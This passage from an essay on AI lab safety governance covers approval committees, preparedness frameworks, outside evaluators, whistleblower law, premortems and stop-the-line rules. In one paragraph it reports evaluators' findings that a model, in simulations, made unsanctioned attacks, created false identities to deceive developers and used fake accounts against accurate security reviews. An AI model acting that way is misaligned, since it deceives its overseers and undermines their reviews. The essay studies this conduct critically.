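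OpenAI's well-being council had only the first of these powers, as did the Google reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. Google launched it anyway. The council had some advantages over the reviewers. Its members were unanimous, and their careers did not depend on OpenAI the way Beiermeister's did.

A company can strengthen advice with little effort by requiring the leader to answer it in writing before the launch. OceanGate never formally answered David Lochridge's inspection report. Under such a rule, Stockton Rush would have had to address the separated layers in the hull, though he could still have disagreed with the report. Written answers also create the record of past disagreements that a leader needs to know whether his staff are overcautious.

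### Committees that must approve a launch

When a launch needs a committee's approval, it cannot go ahead until the members are satisfied. This reverses the burden of proof that defeated Thiokol's engineers. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board for this purpose. Yet in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. The New York Times reported this in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, but later confirmed it. In 2026 the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heard testimony about the breach.

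Microsoft already had the model and could start the test without asking, so nobody had to overrule the board. A committee can refuse only the launches that somebody submits to it. A lab could close this gap by making approval a technical step, with the committee holding a key that a model needs before it can serve users. That would be harder when a partner has its own copy of the model.

The test in India was small, so it may not have put many people at risk. But such a rule is also easiest to skip in small tests, because managers can tell themselves that the real launch comes later.

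In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that OpenAI had brought its safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group of its own staff, whose chair serves for one year. Under the updated Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published that month, this group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse their decisions. Altman was one of that committee's first members but left in 2024, when Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair.

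Altman's departure made the committee more independent of the person whose decisions it reviews. The staff group is less independent, because its members work for the executives they advise. OpenAI did not name those members in the framework, although its spokesperson identified the chair. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, and who was responsible.

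### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Committees depend on others to find the dangers they consider. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team did much of that work by assessing whether models could contribute to a catastrophe. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Next Web had repeated the report without first asking OpenAI for comment, and later said it should have asked. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

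The two sides agree on some of the facts, as the Financial Times had also reported that senior people in existing teams now handled the separate subjects. The dispute is largely over whether a group that OpenAI has divided in this way is still a team. The group's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI.

There is a reasonable case for dividing safety work among product teams. Warnings sent to a central team can go unread, while a specialist who works beside the engineers may see a problem sooner and know whom to tell. But this puts the people best placed to notice a danger in groups that are trying to ship the product. They may also each know about only part of a larger problem, as OpenAI's staff did in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

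The team had been unstable for some time. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in spring 2025. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry was the only person in a safety job "who was empowered at all".

Later events partly support OpenAI. In early August it slowed its next model because of the model's hacking ability, and in September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so the new arrangement did not prevent it from stopping. The Next Web had proposed judging the change by whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI itself disclosed the September pause in training, and Jain explained the cancellation to the press. But the company has not said who made the August decision, and it made both decisions under close scrutiny.

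### Limits fixed in advance

An objector is in a stronger position if the company has already agreed what would count as too dangerous. The night before the Challenger launch, Lawrence Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule at the last moment. If NASA had adopted the 53°F limit months earlier, the engineers would only have had to show that the forecast was below it, and the managers would have had to argue for an exception.

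Whoever sets such a limit can usually change it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it judged that pausing unilaterally would do more harm than good. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, generally welcomed the framework but objected that the company had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models trained for dangerous specialities such as bioengineering.

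OpenAI's limit on hacking ability had some effect, since the slowdown in August came after a finding that the next model had reached the level OpenAI calls Critical. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical for cybersecurity, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. That did not necessarily break the rule, because the framework ties each level of danger to safeguards rather than to a ban. But the dispute is then about whether the safeguards are good enough rather than about a test score, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

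California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives these limits some legal force. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may still weaken their limits, but they must publicly explain any important change within 30 days.

The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The Next Web put OpenAI's revenue in August at a rate of more than $40 billion a year, so the company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be $1.2 billion on revenue of $40 billion.

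### Evaluators from outside

Outside evaluators do not need to worry about promotion, and they can compare labs. Most test finished models. An evaluator with employee-level access could also read internal messages, watch a model during training and question the people who built it. METR had close to this level of access when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

Access to a model does not give an evaluator authority over its release. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson recounts that it created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but the head of the institute's alignment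 testing pointed out that it also attacked targets it had described as real. The institute could publish its findings and advise OpenAI, but it could not withdraw the model.

A company can also limit what evaluators learn. Within weeks of Altman's promise to let outside auditors work inside OpenAI, the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR. According to Chan, OpenAI attributed his dismissal and those of two other researchers to a "breach of trust". Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

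A company would find it harder to manage an evaluator whose contract guaranteed continued access and let it publish its conclusions, minus any technical secrets, without permission. But the company would still decide whether to launch. Jackson therefore wants governments to assess models and judge whether they are safe enough. He thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have made that decision itself, because its rivals have strong reasons to choose differently. A government could also be wrong or slow, and somebody would have to hear objections to its decisions too.

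### Legal protection for whistleblowers

At companies that develop the most advanced models, SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

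The second ground matters because a lab can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and regularly tell their directors about the reports. An executive could still reject the two OpenAI employees' request for better monitoring, but if they used the channel, he could not lawfully keep their report from the directors.

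The threshold excludes many concerns. For example, a tester who thinks a chatbot flatters vulnerable users may be worried about many separate injuries rather than one incident that harms 50 people. The Act also does not list nonprofit evaluators among the recipients of protected reports, so an employee who takes her concern to METR instead of the attorney general may have no claim under it.

The European rules protect more people but cover fewer subjects, because a report has to concern a breach of EU law. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond within three months. If nobody takes appropriate action, or the public is in imminent danger, the whistleblower may be able to go to the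 press and stay protected. The European Commission's AI Office also runs a channel for anonymous reports. But a researcher in San Francisco may find it hard to use these protections against an American employer.

Neither law has been in force long enough to show how well it works. Lochridge's experience is a warning about enforcement, because he dropped his complaint against OceanGate before federal investigators started work on it.

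### Imagining that the launch has failed

Other methods try to bring out objections before anyone has to fight for them. In a premortem, a team about to approve a plan imagines that it has already failed badly, and each person writes down reasons for the failure. The leader then asks each person in turn for one reason at a time. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, described the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007).

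The method deals with several of the beliefs that keep employees quiet. Employees can raise problems without embarrassing the boss, who has asked everyone to find fault, and they don't need solid data, because the failure is imaginary. They write before they talk, so a fact that only one person knows is more likely to reach the group. Unlike an appointed devil's advocate, each person can give the reason she believes.

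Premortems have less experimental support than their popularity suggests. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to judge a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. Some did a premortem, and others criticised the plan, listed its drawbacks or gave arguments on both sides. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan the most. Lowering confidence is useful if people start out too confident, but the experiment did not show that premortems led to better decisions.

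Klein also cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. Mitchell and her colleagues found that people gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they treated an outcome as certain, but that doesn't necessarily mean the reasons were more accurate.

A premortem takes perhaps an hour, so even modest benefits would justify holding one before a major launch. But the leader may listen politely and change nothing, in which case staff would soon treat it as a formality.

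### The right to stop the line

At Toyota, a factory worker's objection can stop production. Anyone on the assembly line who sees a defect can pull a cord to call a team leader. If the two of them cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area, the line stops.

The best-known evidence comes from a General Motors factory in Fremont, California. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and bad labour relations, then reopened it two years later in a joint venture with Toyota. Toyota ran production and hired most of the workers from the old workforce. In *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993), Paul Adler found that within about two years the plant's productivity and quality were the best in General Motors and close to those of Toyota's factory in Japan.

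The workers were largely the same, so their character had not caused the earlier trouble. But Toyota also brought in new training, small teams and a commitment to avoid layoffs, so we cannot credit the cord alone for the improvement. Job security may have been essential to the cord's success, because people are more willing to stop a factory when they don't expect to lose their jobs for it.

The cord also works because most pulls cause little disruption. A worker asks for a few minutes of attention, and the whole line stops only if that doesn't fix the problem. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious security alerts works in a similar way. Cancelling a launch is a much bigger step, and employees will usually stay silent if it is their only way to object.

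A right to stop a launch is of little use if nobody dares to use it. OceanGate had a rule for cancelling dives, but investigators found no dive cancelled under it. A lab could test its rule by counting how often people use it. If nobody stops anything for a year, the lab may be very safe, but more likely people are afraid to use the rule or do not know they can.

### Delay, false alarms and office politics

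Giving everyone a veto would stop many sound launches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 testers examine each model, and each independently objects to 20% of faulty models and 2% of sound ones. The table shows how often they would stop a launch under two rules.

| Objections needed to stop a launch | Faulty models stopped | Sound models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 33% |
| Two | 93% | 6% |

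Requiring a second objector removes most of the false alarms and still catches nearly all the faults, but only if every tester has some chance of noticing the problem. If only one specialist understands the part that is about to fail, she can't stop the launch alone under a rule that requires two objectors. A lab could let one person pause a launch for a day or two while others look at her evidence, and require more support for a longer delay.

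When a product would help people, delaying it also harms them, and a competitor may use the time. Jackson suggests that Anthropic might want to take advantage of OpenAI's setbacks, and that companies further behind have a strong incentive to ignore safety concerns. If less careful labs gain customers whenever a careful one stops, a strict rule at one company protects the public less than intended.

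People can also object for reasons unrelated to safety. A manager might use a safety review to delay a rival's project, or to win staff and computing power for their own team. Similarly, when AI lab employees petitioned Washington for ways to slow AI down, some critics said the leading companies were trying to change the rules because they were losing ground, according to Huxiu. On the day the petition gained wide attention, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed its approach, although Meta's chief scientist had signed it.

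An objection can be correct even if the person raising it has a bad motive, so a leader still has to look at the evidence. He can make bad-faith objections less rewarding by asking every objector what she thinks will go wrong and which test result would change her mind. Someone with a real worry can usually answer, and would want the test done. The leader can fairly ask the same questions of the executive who wants to launch.
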